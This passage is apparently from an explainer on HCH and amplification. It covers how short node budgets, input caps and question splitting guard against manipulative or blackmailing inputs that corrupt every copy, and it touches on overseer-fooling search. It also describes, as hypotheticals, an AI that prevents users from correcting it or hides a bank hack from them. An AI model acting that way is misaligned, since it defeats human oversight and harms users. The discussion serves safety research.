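The challenge is strongest for knowledge that the human h lacks. If h knows calculus, every copy knows it from the start, and no node has to spend any of T learning it. But the challenge will eventually arise in any tree meant to go beyond what h already knows.

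### Whether better notes can replace memory

One reply is that people already build on each other's work through writing, so scientists don't have to rediscover calculus and a newcomer needs only the conclusions. In the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, Christiano asked a sceptical commenter whether 100,000 scientists working for a week each, one after another, could not match one scientist working for a year. The commenter said he would be surprised if they couldn't. He was more doubtful about a trillion scientists with ten minutes each, and thought that ten million of them couldn't match one scientist with a week unless they worked as human transistors. Assuming a 40-hour week, the trillion have about 40,000 times as much total time as the 100,000 with a week each, and the ten million have the same advantage over the one scientist, so a shortage of hours doesn't explain his doubts.

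He was concerned about the time it takes to catch up. He compared the scientists to alchemists, who could get only as far as one lifetime of study allowed because each generation first had to absorb the previous generation's work. He guessed that a newcomer might need a day or two to absorb the earlier work. Someone with a week would then have most of it left to make progress, but someone with half an hour would run out of time before contributing anything.

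Suppose catching up on a project always takes a tenth as long as the original work. Once a project has 2.5 hours of progress behind it, a newcomer with 15 minutes spends the whole session reading, and adding more newcomers doesn't help. The limit is 10 hours of progress if each worker has an hour, and 400 hours if each has a 40-hour week. Under this assumption, no sequence of workers, however long, gets further than ten times each worker's time budget T. Better notes raise the multiple, but only notes that stay the same length as the project grows would remove the limit.

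Christiano rejected the premise that one person must absorb everything. For example, a theory might state that reality is the only thing that satisfies both condition A and condition B. One node can be responsible for A and another for B. To test a new observation against the theory, a third node asks each whether the observation fits and combines their answers. If knowledge divides like this, how much one person can read in 15 minutes no longer limits how much knowledge the tree can hold.

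Another commenter doubted that interesting problems have this form. He pointed to the simplex algorithm, a standard method for finding the best solution under linear constraints. Its entire state fits into a table, so a new worker can carry out one step and pass the table on. He suspected that creative science has a "wide" state, made up of the current idea, everything tried before and many judgments about where to look next. A new scientist might need a week to digest all of it, and then have no time left. Christiano answered that nodes can divide a wide state among themselves, but that it is still an open question whether this works. If one branch needs what another has found, it can rerun that whole branch as a subcall. The repetition adds a lot of work, but HCH has no limit on B.

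Christiano also claimed that anything a person can formalize is easy to distribute. On this view, intuition about calculus reaches conclusions that formal rules also reach, but much faster. This is a good answer for calculus, which mathematicians have already formalized, but it doesn't explain how people with 15 minutes would arrive at the right formalism. Relying on formalization also brings back Yudkowsky's worry about understanding. Christiano noted that if people only manipulate formal statements, someone must still be able to tell whether a hypothesis merely predicts the world or is doing something harmful.

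### Skills that people cannot put into words

Some knowledge never gets written down in the notes. A fluent translator often knows how to translate a sentence without being able to give a rule. For example, the English "you" can be *tu* or *vous* in French, depending on the speakers' relationship. A translator who has read the whole scene picks one without thinking about it. A node that receives only "Are you coming?" has to know that there is a choice to make, and then ask someone to find out about the relationship.

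How much text a node can see matters more here than T. A bilingual person can easily read and translate a paragraph in fifteen minutes, so a high-bandwidth overseer keeps most of the skill of translating, though on page 200 of a novel they may not know what page 12 established. A low-bandwidth overseer loses much more. Saunders credits Wei Dai with the point that a tree of such overseers won't reason as a person does. People draw on implicit knowledge when they see a whole task, and nobody can fully explain that knowledge or divide it into pieces.

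Christiano accepted this and, in his discussion under Yudkowsky's post, thanked Dai for what he called a tight impossibility argument. A person may have learned a skill in a form that works only on the kind of input they trained on. If a node never sees such an input, no arrangement of questions can draw the skill out. The tree then has to rebuild the skill from scratch. If the skill depends on facts about the world, such as how the French address their colleagues, the tree also needs access to the world, because thinking alone can't reveal those facts.

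He doesn't think this is fatal, because he never expected amplification to preserve everything a person knows. He thinks the tree needs to be good at turning data into decisions, and can then learn the facts as they come in. His proposed test is whether the person would still be "universal" if they had never trained in the skill, meaning they could still reach arbitrarily sophisticated behaviour in a large enough tree.

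Saunders reports that Christiano is content to consult human translators, provided that the tree can use their answers safely. This works because people outside the tree have already spent years learning languages, but there is no such expert to consult on a subject that nobody has studied yet. Even with translators, a node that doesn't know French can't check a translation directly. It can compare several translators, or ask one to translate the text back, but it still has to decide whom to trust.

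A tree might also replace the skill with explicit reasoning. Saunders quotes Christiano's account of a game in which two debaters try to convince a judge of what an image shows. One claims that it shows a cat because it has pointy ears, then that two lines meeting at a 60-degree angle separate the left ear from the background, and continues with narrower claims until they reach a single pixel, which the judge may look at. After three rounds, Christiano believed the honest debater could win quite easily. He inferred that a tree could follow such claims in reverse, starting with pixels and ending with "cat". Three informal games are thin evidence, and the debaters knew which claims to make because they could see the whole picture, while a tree would first have to find the ears. Saunders concludes that with low-bandwidth overseers, people would first have to work out how to reason explicitly,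 and the AI would then learn that reasoning. He no longer thinks "learning to reason from humans" describes this accurately.

### Insight and search

Insight is harder still to divide, because the person who has it often can't say where it came from. Alex Zhu's *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?* uses the Indian mathematician Srinivasa Ramanujan as its example. Ramanujan recorded nearly 3,900 results, many of them completely new, and later mathematicians have confirmed nearly all of them. In a well-known story, he was given a puzzle about a street with houses numbered from 1 to n, where n is between 50 and 500 and the numbers to the left of house x add up to the same total as the numbers to its right. Asked to find n and x, he replied with a continued fraction that solved every puzzle of this kind. He explained that he had known at once that the answer was a continued fraction, and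 had then asked himself which one.

A tree can solve the puzzle as stated by search. The two totals are equal exactly when

x² = n(n + 1)/2.

There are 451 possible values of n, so 451 nodes can test one each, and only n = 288 works, with x = 204. Ramanujan's answer covers streets of every length. Multiplying the equation by 8 and rearranging it gives

(2n + 1)² − 2(2x)² = 1,

and the solutions come from every second fraction in the continued fraction for √2. These are 3/2, 17/12, 99/70, 577/408 and so on, with 2n + 1 on top and 2x below. The fourth gives n = 288 and x = 204 again. Any node can confirm that 577² − 2 × 408² = 1 in a couple of minutes. Thinking of √2 at all is the difficult part, unless somebody recognizes the rearranged equation from a book.

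Zhu was interested in the idea that HCH may have to "epistemically dominate" AI systems in order to supervise them, which means roughly that it would have to know anything they can be said to know. An AI theorem prover that reasons as Ramanujan did would be a hard case. Zhu thought that explicit verbal steps are adequate for verifying Ramanujan's results, but he saw no reason why they should reproduce the intuitions behind those results, since, as far as he knew, no later mathematician had shared Ramanujan's style of reasoning.

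One reader suggested that HCH could take the theorem prover apart, work out why it succeeds, and reason the same way, but doubted that this would be quick. It might require new theory, such as an account of how to assign probabilities to mathematical claims before proving them, and the necessary budget could grow much faster than the prover's size. A weaker requirement would be that HCH reject any computation it can't understand within a fixed multiple of the computation's own length. This is safer, but HCH would give up the results of a prover like Ramanujan.

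Another reply, under a second copy of *Can HCH epistemically dominate Ramanujan?*, was that Ramanujan's thinking was not wholly different from that of other brilliant mathematicians, so anyone who can imitate a modern Fields medallist should be able to imitate him. This may well be true, but it makes the tree's ability depend mostly on the choice of h. A medallist with only 15 minutes still has decades of training to draw on. Choosing a medallist as h would bring that insight into the tree, but the reply leaves open whether a tree of ordinary people could develop it.

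Christiano's general answer, in the discussion under Yudkowsky's post, is that brute-force search can replace a stroke of insight. Many nodes propose ideas, perhaps at random, and others test them. If a person has a one-in-a-million chance of hitting on the right idea in 15 minutes, a million independent attempts have about a 63% chance of finding it, and three million have about a 95% chance. An ideal HCH can make that many attempts.

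Search becomes much harder if an insight has several parts. Suppose it needs ten ideas in a row, each with a one-in-a-thousand chance per attempt. If a node can recognize each good idea as it comes up, the search takes about 10,000 attempts on average. If the ideas make sense only once all ten are in place, it takes about 10³⁰. Experienced researchers can often sense whether a half-finished idea is promising, and they seem to acquire this sense by spending a long time on a problem. Search therefore replaces the moment of insight more easily than it replaces the judgment that guides the search. It also requires a reliable test at the end, since a powerful search may find something that merely fools its evaluators. Christiano takes this risk seriously and hopes that the nodes can divide up the evaluation even where they can't divide up the insight.

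### Giving some nodes more time

If a week is enough to learn a subject and 15 minutes is not, a designer could give some nodes a week. This is the most direct reply to Yudkowsky, who accepts that a civilization of long-lived copies of Christiano would ease his worry about ability. He had understood from Christiano that the one-day limit came from the requirements of training. A model that imitates people needs many examples of their work, and there would be too few if each took a month.

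If training needs 10,000 examples and each takes 15 minutes, the total is 2,500 hours of human work. If each takes eight hours, the total is 80,000 hours, or 40 years of full-time work for one person. At 160 hours each, it is 800 years. If one example in a hundred takes 40 hours and the rest take 15 minutes, the total is 6,475 hours, less than three times what it would be if every example took 15 minutes.

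A mixture like this looks affordable, and it suits the way the losses arise, because someone who has spent a week on a subject can write the definitions and divide the problem, and people with 15 minutes can then do much of the rest. But a model would have only 100 long examples to learn the hardest part of the work from. And the more the result depends on the people with a week, the less we learn from it about whether short thinking can replace long thinking.

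### Checking long work in a short time

Short budgets look much better when the task is to check someone else's answer. Brown-Cohen and Irving's work on doubly-efficient debate makes this precise. In earlier debate theorems, the debaters had unlimited computing power. In doubly-efficient debate, the honest debater needs to do only about as much work as the disputed computation takes, even against a far more powerful opponent, and the judge checks only a small part of that computation.

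In a debate over the 256 hours of work from the halving example, one debater presents the notes from all 1,024 sessions and the conclusion. The other names a session and claims that its notes don't follow from the notes before it. The judge reads that session's starting notes, does the 15 minutes of work and compares the results. If they match, the objection fails. If nobody can point to a faulty session, every step holds, and so does the conclusion. The judge has then checked all 1,024 sessions by doing the work of one, but may never understand the subject as a whole.

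The method works only if someone can write the argument as steps that a person can judge one at a time, and if an opponent can find the bad step. An argument may be so large and tangled that an honest debater is sure it contains a flaw but can't say where, a problem known as obfuscated arguments. Ramanujan's results now meet the first condition, because later mathematicians have proved nearly all of them. His own reply to the puzzle would not have met it, because he gave the continued fraction without a derivation.

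A debate judge with 15 minutes can check months of thinking if it ends in a written argument. Much of what a person learns in that time never takes that form. Someone who has worked on a problem for a year may be right that an approach will fail, but have no better reason than its resemblance to others that failed. In a debate, that opinion carries no weight until someone turns it into steps the judge can check, which may take as long as the original work.

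## Short budgets as a defence against harmful inputs

The main safety argument for short budgets is that they limit what a node can read. Someone who works on a problem for a year reads a great deal, and something they read might persuade them to stop helping. An ordinary research team would lose one researcher this way. In an HCH tree, every node is a copy of the same person, so a text that persuades one node to stop helping will persuade any other node that reads it.

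### One text, many copies

Copies protect each other fairly well against random lapses, since the others can outvote one node that makes a mistake, but not against an attack, which works on every copy. Christiano gives the example of a clever argument that convinces a node to sabotage the tree. If ten copies were shown that argument, it would convince all of them.

In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, Saunders suggests that an attack could be a misleading philosophical argument, blackmail, or a human version of the altered images that fool image classifiers. It might arrive with the original question, or a node might come across it by chance. A node corrupted by the attack can then try to pass it on to others. A larger tree has more nodes that could run into an attack, and one corrupted node is enough to start the spread.

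Nobody knows whether harmful inputs exist for a careful, well-informed person. Political manifestos have led many people to abandon their old goals, but a designer can choose an h who is hard to convert and warn them in advance. Some threats are harder to dismiss. For example, a node might run an automated theorem prover and get back a valid proof that someone will simulate and torture many copies of the node unless it gives a certain answer. No one has yet met a convincing threat of this kind, but people have explored only a small part of the space of possible arguments, and a huge tree would explore much more of it. A rival with a powerful search program could also look for a question that seems harmless at the top of the tree but leads some node far below to write the harmful text itself.

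A person with 30 seconds can't read a long argument, so a short time budget T keeps out at least the long attacks. How much protection this gives depends on the length of the shortest effective attack.

### Pieces too simple to contain an attack

Christiano uses the term "security amplification" for combining many cooperative nodes into a group that is harder to attack than any one of them. The tree splits a dangerous question into pieces until none of them is dangerous.

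Suppose every question has a measurable complexity k. Let k_A be the complexity of the simplest attack on one person, and k₀ the level at which questions are too simple to split. Christiano hopes that k₀ is smaller than k_A. If so, the group can split any question at or above k_A until every piece falls below it. No question below k_A is an attack, so every node that handles a piece stays cooperative, and an attack on the whole group has to be more complex than k_A. A designer can then build a larger group whose members are groups of this kind. Each repetition should raise the threshold, until no one could find an attack in practice.

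One of Christiano's examples is a person who fails whenever they see the phrase "not playing solitaire". When a sentence with this phrase reaches the tree, the top node sees only a pointer to it. Other nodes look at one word each, and further nodes combine the meanings into something like "the claim that [x] does not have property [z]". Together, the nodes can work out what the sentence means without anyone reading the three words together or knowing that the phrase is dangerous. The nodes can also vary their own wording at random, so an adversary can't predict which phrases will turn up in a workspace.

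It is harder to see how splitting would protect a tree from a bad argument, because somebody has to judge whether the argument is good. A node would have to decide whether conclusion [x] follows from premises [a] and [b] without opening all three. Christiano thinks people can often find a procedure at least slightly more abstract than consulting their intuition, and that they would trust it more. But he can imagine an argument that persuades someone, still seems persuasive when they examine how it did so, and survives every further round of examination. Splitting would never stop such an argument. He isn't sure it should count as an attack, though, since a person who accepts it after all that scrutiny seems to do so for reasons they endorse.

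The scheme also needs a definition of complexity. Christiano imagines asking a person to pick a question at random, by any method that isn't deliberately malicious. They might type random characters, think of an event in their own life, or choose a broad topic and keep narrowing it down. Half the time, they pick another random question and take one of the subquestions that come up in answering it. If this process produces the question Q with probability µ(Q), its complexity is

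k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

A question that comes up once in 1,024 (2^10) draws has a complexity of 10 bits. If the simplest attack has a complexity of n bits, a person would have to draw roughly 2^n random questions before finding an attack.

On this definition, splitting a question makes it simpler only if the piece reveals little about where it came from. The subquestion "When did [a] happen?" could belong to an inquiry into the causes of the Great Depression or into the consequences of the Spanish flu. Because many questions lead to it, it comes up often, and its complexity is low. Suppose that each of the questions Q₁, Q₂ and so on that lead to a subquestion Q′ has N subquestions. The random process reaches Q′ through them with probability

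(µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …) / 2N,

where the 2 is there because the person picks a subquestion only half the time. Q′ is therefore simpler than each of its parents as long as no parent accounts for more than 1/(2N) of their total probability. If N is 16, the limit is 1/32, so a subquestion has to hide at least 5 bits of information about its parent.

As a made-up example, suppose that 1,024 equally likely questions, each with a complexity of 40 bits, all lead to the same subquestion. The subquestion hides 10 bits, which identify the question it came from. With N at 16, it comes up at least 1,024/32 = 32 times as often as any single parent, so its complexity is at most 35 bits, a reduction of at least 5. At 5 bits per round of splitting, it takes 15 rounds to get from 100 bits to below 27, and if every node makes 16 subcalls, the lowest level has about 10¹⁸ nodes. The ideal HCH can be this large,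 but in a real system the main drawback of this defence would be the depth and number of nodes it requires. If only one parent could have produced the subquestion, the formula doesn't guarantee any reduction.

Christiano doesn't think this definition is the right one and expects that someone can improve on it. A better definition would probably still require hiding information, though, because a piece that reveals the whole question also reveals anything harmful in it.

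### How many inputs people can test

Christiano bases his estimate of what is safe on how many queries a team could test. A person who writes a query every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, produces about 200,000 a year, so ten people produce 2 million. People who actively look for attacks should find them 10 to 1,000 times as often as people who draw queries at random. A year's work by ten people is then equivalent to testing between 20 million and 2 billion random queries, so he considers it easy to check whether 100 million (10⁸) random queries contain an attack.

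He would be surprised if such a search found anything that worked on a thoughtful researcher briefed on the known dangers. If it did, he suspects that better training could protect the researcher. He feels "pretty safe" assuming that 10⁸ queries (about 27 bits) contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), and he doesn't know where in between attacks would start to appear.

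These are judgments about what a search would find, because nobody has carried one out. If 100 million random queries contained no attack, we could be 95% confident that attacks make up less than about 3 in 100 million of such queries. But an adversary doesn't choose queries at random, and could use an attack far too rare for the testers to have found. The test therefore protects a tree only if its nodes never see anything much more complex than what the testers covered.

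A longer T makes testing slower. If an attack takes 15 minutes of reading and thinking to work, someone has to spend 15 minutes on each test, 30 times as long as a 30-second test. Ten people would do about 80,000 tests a year, equivalent to at most 80 million random queries, and would need between 15 months and 125 years to cover 10⁸. This is a serious slowdown, but hiring 30 times as many testers would make up for it.

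Each extra word multiplies the number of possible inputs, so the number grows exponentially with reading time, and nothing comparable can make up for that growth. Saunders equates 10³⁰ inputs with 38 words of typical English, which implies that each word multiplies the number by about six. The table extends this to longer texts, assuming a reading speed of 240 words a minute, a working year of 2,000 hours, and testers who spend the whole reading time on each test.

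| Reading time | Words read | Possible inputs | Tests per person in a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 seconds | 10 | about 10⁸ | 2.9 million |
| 9.5 seconds | 38 | about 10³⁰ | 760,000 |
| 30 seconds | 120 | about 10⁹⁵ | 240,000 |
| 15 minutes | 3,600 | about 10²⁸⁰⁰ | 8,000 |
| 8 hours | 115,200 | about 10⁹¹⁰⁰⁰ | 250 |

From the first row to the fourth, the number of tests falls by a factor of 360, while the number of possible inputs gains almost 2,800 zeros. Each additional second of reading multiplies the number of possible inputs by more than a thousand. Most of these texts are surely harmless, but nobody could test them all to confirm it.

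### Why minutes are not short enough

On these assumptions, a person can read through Christiano's whole range, from probably safe to probably unsafe, in less than ten seconds. A node with one minute can read far more than that. Cutting T from a day to 15 minutes rules out attacks that need a book or a long conversation, and it gives a corrupted node less time to do damage. But it still leaves far more possible inputs than people could check. A time limit alone could make checking feasible only if it were a few seconds long.

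A node with a few seconds can do little besides read. At the 40 words a minute assumed earlier for writing, a ten-word subquestion takes 15 seconds. Someone with ten seconds could read 38 words but not reply to them. Raising T to 30 seconds would give them time to read ten words, think briefly and write ten, but they could also spend all 30 seconds reading 120 words. Any budget long enough for writing a reply is also long enough for reading too much.

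Time is also a poor measure of input other than text. Saunders equates Christiano's range with 6 to 24 pixels of a 16-shade greyscale image. A person can take in a whole photograph at a glance, so even a one-second limit would let through far more than the range allows.

The designer therefore needs a separate cap on input, and can then set T independently. A node might see ten words and have 15 minutes to think about them. Thinking still carries some risk, because someone may reach a dangerous idea unaided. In a harder version of Christiano's example, the person fails just by thinking of "not playing solitaire", so they might fail after reading "not playing so" and guessing how it ends. But if the set of inputs is fixed, testers can look for such failures in advance by giving people the same input and the same 15 minutes. Extra thinking time makes those tests longer but doesn't increase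 the number of inputs.

Counting words is an imprecise way to set the cap. Ten words of typical English allow about 10⁸ possibilities because most words are easy to predict from the ones before, but an attacker has no reason to write typical English. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁴⁰ strings of ten arbitrary words, well beyond the number Christiano distrusts. A limit of 10⁸ possibilities allows only two arbitrary words. The tree therefore needs a definite list of permitted inputs, or a rule that rejects unlikely text however short it is.

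The cap also has to cover everything a node reads, including the answers to its subquestions and the output of any program it runs. If a node asks 16 subquestions and may read 38 words in total, the question and the answers get about two words each, so the node would have to leave most answers behind pointers and ask other nodes about them. Bringing in a new worker after every subcall doesn't relax the limit if each one reads the entire workspace, since the notes and answers then have to fit under the cap together.

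Many of the longer budgets in the literature predate this argument. In the discussion under his *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* (2018), Wei Dai recalls that in March 2016 he described a node to Christiano as an uploaded person who has one day to work, writes down any thoughts worth saving, and is then reset. Christiano didn't object. That October, Christiano came up with security amplification, and the new nodes were very different from the one Dai had described. Dai thought that even readers who understood the change might still rely on intuitions from the older picture, and he wished Christiano had told them to discard those intuitions.

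### A node that a table could replace

If a node can receive only inputs from a fixed list, we could in principle record the person's response to each input and replace the person with the resulting table. If the person's responses vary, we would record several for each input. Filling in 10⁸ entries at 15 minutes each would take one person 12,500 years of work, so this is more a thought experiment than a plan. Saunders uses it to test intuitions, since anyone who doubts that a vast number of lookups in a fixed table could accomplish a task should also doubt that a low-bandwidth tree could.

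Any person could be replaced by a finite lookup table, since nobody can read more than a finite amount in a lifetime. For a low-bandwidth node, the table is small enough that people could hope to check it. Limiting the node this way also moves the useful thinking to before the tree runs. In the discussion under *Can corrigibility be learned safely?*, Saunders points out that there is no limit on preparation. People could train the person in AI safety for a long time, write a manual on how to split questions without causing harm, and try to provoke mistakes. A node with 15 minutes could then apply what a community of researchers had worked out over years.

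Such a node may be able to do too little. Christiano calls it an "impoverished overseer", able to respond only to the billion or so most common queries. It loses some of the person's skills. For example, the translator may no longer see a whole sentence. Christiano asks whether a large enough tree of such nodes would still be universal.

In one sense, a small set of responses is clearly enough, by the one-step-per-node argument. Some universal Turing machines have seven states and four symbols, so with pointers a table of 28 entries, one for each combination, can carry out any computation. But somebody still has to write the program, and Christiano wants a set of simple responses that makes the tree more capable as it grows and never leads it to work against its users. He calls this a "core" for reasoning and thinks that finding a small one probably requires a better understanding of intelligence.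 If amplification works well at all, he gives about even odds that it will use an explicit core that people understand rather than a messy one learned from humans.

Dai questioned what the person contributes. If nodes follow instructions on small inputs without drawing on their wider knowledge, they are human transistors again, and a programmer could just write the algorithm. Christiano gave two reasons for continuing with the approach. The more important one, in his view, was that amplification might turn an algorithm that is far too slow to run into one that is fast enough to compete. Dai observed, and Christiano accepted, that this benefit doesn't require a human at the node. Christiano also thought that a person can do much more with a small input than hand-written code can. For example, a node asked to "List some facts that relate humans, age, and the ocean" might reply that young humans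 don't know how to swim in the ocean. The request has only ten words, but answering it takes common sense that would be very tedious to program.

### Harmful ideas in small pieces

A limit on message length stops a corrupted node from sending its parent a whole manifesto in one message, but it doesn't necessarily keep out the manifesto's ideas. The first message only has to make the parent curious enough to ask a follow-up question, and the reply can prompt another. Suppose messages are limited to 280 characters, or about 50 words. At 240 words a minute, a parent with 15 minutes could read 72 of them, or 3,600 words, as many as if the text had arrived in one piece. Converting someone this way would be difficult, but not obviously impossible.

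A cap on the whole workspace is a better defence because no node ever accumulates the 72 messages. The parent would have to hand over to a successor who sees only a short summary, and the conversion would continue only if that summary made the successor ask the next question. This might still happen, since a ten-word note can steer an inquiry without being an attack, but every step would have to work on someone who hasn't seen the previous ones.

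The defence also depends on pointers staying closed. A corrupted node can hide a long text behind a pointer and send the message "Read [3] before you answer". A high-bandwidth node would open it, but a low-bandwidth node could look only at permitted pieces. To learn what the whole text means, it would have to ask other nodes that are under the same restriction.

Some defences don't rely on T or on a cap. A rulebook could bar nodes from running open-ended searches by computer and from answering political questions or questions about threats. The tree would then be no help with moral and political problems, even when its users needed it most. A second set of nodes could read the records of the first and remove any that seem corrupted. This roughly doubles the work, and if the checkers are copies of the same person, the text that corrupted the first node could corrupt them too.

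### Patterns that need no attacker

Security amplification assumes that harm comes from a rare and complex input, but some harmful patterns may be common and simple. For example, if very sad questions lead a person to write very sad subquestions, the sadness would spread down the tree without anyone intending harm. Such a pattern would be an attractor, a set of states that a system tends to stay in once it gets there. Here the states are messages, and a node that receives a message in the set tends to send another from the same set.

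The most durable patterns are probably self-correcting. A sequence of flashing lights that compelled people to pass it on would be fragile, since one copying error could break it. An exaggerated version of an ordinary trait, such as excessive caution or loyalty to a favourite theory, would last longer, because if a message showed a little less of it than usual, the next node's own temperament would restore it. Testers looking for attacks would have no reason to flag such messages, and a cap on input wouldn't exclude them, because ten words are enough to convey a mood or a way of framing a problem.

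One person thinking alone can get stuck in much the same way. A tree is more exposed because all its nodes share a temperament, messages carry much less information than memories, and each node is expected to return something that looks like an answer. More time per node doesn't remove these differences. The argument about sad messages comes from a discussion in which each node has two weeks. Its author suspected that if the person starts in an unproductive frame of mind, every copy will too, and each will interpret the others' replies to fit that frame of mind. Asking many copies for arguments that might change one's mind would then mostly lead back to the attractors.

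Language models already show vaguely similar behaviour. According to *models have some pretty funny attractor states*, when people connect two instances of Anthropic's model Claude without explaining the setup, Sonnet and Haiku versions often struggle to accept that they are talking to another Claude, and even Opus 4.5 sometimes fails to work it out. This is weak evidence about HCH, because a free conversation between two models is very different from a tree that answers questions. It does suggest a precaution: telling nodes plainly that the replies come from copies of themselves. A person who knows this has less reason to be impressed when the replies agree with them.

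A common reply is that human research faces the same danger. If a large and reliable imitation of a group of researchers would end up in some strange attractor, the researchers themselves presumably would too, given enough time. This reply has some force, but real researchers differ from one another and remember much more than they write down. A designer could restore some of that variety by putting several people with different views at each node. Longer budgets would help with the missing memory, because people with time to learn the earlier results depend less on the mood or framing of a short message.

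### When every node behaves well

Even if no node meets an attack or intends any harm, the group as a whole can act against its users. In Christiano's example, a node asks "What does the user want?" and receives a description of the user's values. It then asks which behaviour is best according to those values. Both questions sound innocent, but the description is bound to be slightly wrong, and the behaviour that scores best on it may include keeping the user from correcting the mistake.

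He suggests a different second question, in effect "My best guess about the user's values is V. What should I do?" A sensible answer takes into account that the guess may be wrong and that it's possible to ask the user. In his discussion with Dai, he adds that a node planning how to achieve V should notice if one of the steps is to keep a meddlesome human from interfering, and should recognize that step as bad. Even for a small task like getting the user toast, a node should ask for a method along with its advantages and drawbacks, not just for the fastest method.

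This sort of care is harder to exercise with tiny inputs. A node that sees only "Which behaviour is best according to V?" can't know that V is a guess about a living person who could object. A designer can put the more careful wording on the list of permitted inputs, but must first know which wordings are dangerous. Christiano accepts that good sense isn't enough and that the person needs to understand what kind of optimization causes the trouble. He considers this an important theoretical problem and expects things to go well mainly because he expects progress on it.

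Christiano is also concerned that a large group may favour ideas that are good at spreading, some of which could come to pursue aims of their own. He thinks applying security amplification to groups as well as individuals would probably deal with this, but says the tools for analysing it are missing. Sceptics see the whole proposal as a bureaucracy, and doubt that one made up of well-behaved officials would necessarily behave well. Christiano later said that the basic approach still seemed plausible to him, but that his specific method for splitting up messages can't work on its own.

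### Whether restricted nodes understand what people want

Dai's main argument in *Can corrigibility be learned safely?* is that a restricted node may lose the disposition that the restriction is meant to protect. That disposition is corrigibility, which roughly means being helpful to users and keeping them in control. To do this, a person forms an impression of the user, uses it to work out what a request means, and weighs the request against the user's other interests. Dai suspects that much of this depends on implicit knowledge, as translation does, so a person may need to see the whole request and its context. A node that sees only a few words at a time would take requests too literally and often wouldn't notice that they were ambiguous.

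The tree could try to learn what people want from humans outside it, but Dai thinks the same problem would arise with them. Showing them large pieces of a situation may corrupt them, and the tree would then learn from their corrupted judgment, while showing them only small pieces wouldn't give it the information it needs. He therefore sees no safe way for the tree to learn corrigibility.

Christiano replied that Dai had taken the word to require too much. Suppose an assistant, told to make money, hacks into the user's bank because it doesn't know the user would object. That is a failure of competence, which Christiano thinks is fairly easy to avoid and not severe enough to be disastrous. If the assistant hides the hack because it knows the user would stop it, it is working against the user. Only the second kind of behaviour has to be reliably prevented, and a node may need much less understanding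 of people to do that. Dai agreed that he had misread the term, and Christiano called the post a reasonable but not decisive objection to his best guess about how amplification could work. Dai still wanted to know whether a tree of such nodes could help people well enough to attract users and protect their interests against less scrupulous competitors.

In the same discussion, Saunders described the choice as a trade-off. Nodes that receive more information could be generally competent, but they might come to pursue bad outcomes. Nodes limited to a small set of inputs might never do that, but they could be too incompetent to produce good results. He was unsure whether any limit in between would make nodes both safe and competent enough. A cap of a few hundred words might do so, or it might be large enough to let attacks through and still too small for common sense to work.

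In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, he says that thinking about low-bandwidth nodes made him more nervous about the whole approach. People acting as high-bandwidth nodes bring common sense about human motives and tend to find solutions that other people can understand, and low-bandwidth nodes lose much of this. He still sees uses for high-bandwidth nodes. If people with 15 minutes and no bandwidth cap can't split tasks, people limited to ten words certainly can't, so experiments with the easier version could settle the question early. He also mentions Christiano's view that training methods aimed at worst-case behaviour might make the final AI system secure even if the people who trained it were not. Failing that, he could imagine using high-bandwidth nodes as a fallback, on limited tasks and for a limited time, until somebody has a design that scales safely.

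## How node time changes the rate of mistakes and drift

Most mistakes in a tree happen without an attack. A node misreads its question or adds wrong, and the node above builds on the result. Ought notes that an error by the top node ruins the whole answer, and that an error further down can do the same if the people who use the reply aren't careful enough. For a given amount of work, a longer T means fewer nodes. Whether this reduces errors depends on whether people make them when handing work over or while doing it.

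### Errors per handover and errors per minute

Suppose, with made-up numbers, that a question takes 250 hours of useful work, that each node loses five minutes to overhead, and that a single failure anywhere spoils the answer. A 15-minute node contributes ten useful minutes, so the tree needs 1,500 of them. If each of N nodes fails independently with probability p, the chance that none fails is

(1 − p)^N.

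Some errors happen when work is handed over, such as an ambiguous subquestion or a reply that omits a caveat. Their risk is about the same however long the node works, so the fourth column of the table gives every node a 0.1% chance of failing. Calculation slips are more likely the longer someone works. For these, the last column assumes a constant error rate per minute, set so that a 15-minute node fails 0.1% of the time and an eight-hour node about 3%.

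| Node time (T) | Nodes | Total working time | No failure, 0.1% per node | No failure, constant rate per minute |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 1,500 | 375 hours | 22% | 22% |
| 1 hour | 273 | 273 hours | 76% | 34% |
| 8 hours | 32 | 256 hours | 97% | 36% |

If the risk of failure depends on the number of handovers, moving from 15 minutes to eight hours turns a probable failure into a near-certain success, but T hardly matters if the risk depends on the hours worked. The remaining gap in the last column is due to overhead, because people with 15 minutes each work 375 hours in total to get 250 hours of useful work done. If people made mistakes only during useful work, all three figures would be 37%.

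Hospital handovers provide a rough check on the five-minute overhead estimate. *Handover patterns*, an observational study of ten handover sessions in intensive care, found that physicians spent an average of just under three minutes on each patient, ranging from nine seconds to more than seven minutes. Three minutes of overhead would reduce the 1,500 nodes to 1,250 and raise the 22% to 29%, which makes little difference. But nearly all of these physicians spoke face to face and worked in the same unit, whereas a node has to write for someone who knows nothing about the problem.

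Speaking face to face also makes it easy to repair a misunderstanding, whereas a node that has replied and disappeared can't repeat anything. In *Critcomms*, a survey of Scottish ambulance clinicians about handing patients over to specialist teams, 84% said they at least sometimes had to repeat information, and 51% reported that the receiving team read it back to them. These figures suggest that handovers often need a second attempt, but they don't provide an error rate to replace the invented 0.1%.

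### Asking several copies

Some failures are so rare that they matter only in a very large tree. Christiano imagines that once in a million days he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. In cousin_it's tree, where 1.1 billion people each work for a day, this would happen about 1,100 times.

Computer engineers deal with random faults by running a calculation three times and taking the majority answer. In October 2016, Christiano proposed something similar for people, which he called reliability amplification. The aim is to combine several copies that usually behave well into a group that does so more reliably. If three copies answer each question independently, the majority is wrong only when at least two of them fail, which has probability

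3p² − 2p³.

For p = 0.1%, this is about 3 in a million. Over the 1,500 questions in the 15-minute tree, the chance of no failure rises from 22% to about 99.6%, and the working time triples to 1,125 hours. Three copies with an hour each would have about a 99.9% chance of no failure and take 819 hours.

This calculation assumes that each question has one right answer and that a program can count the votes. Many questions have more than one good answer, so in Christiano's procedure three copies talk for a while and each proposes an action. Each then marks every proposal they approve of, and the group picks at random among those with the most approvals.

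If ε is the chance that one copy is working against the others, the chance that exactly one of the three is doing so is about 3ε. Picking a proposal at random would then choose the bad one a third of the time, so the failure rate would still be ε. The procedure helps only if the two good copies can recognize good proposals better than chance. If the bad proposal wins only a tenth of the time, the failure rate falls to 0.3ε, and the 15-minute tree succeeds 64% of the time. A group made of three such groups, with nine copies per question, raises this to 87%.

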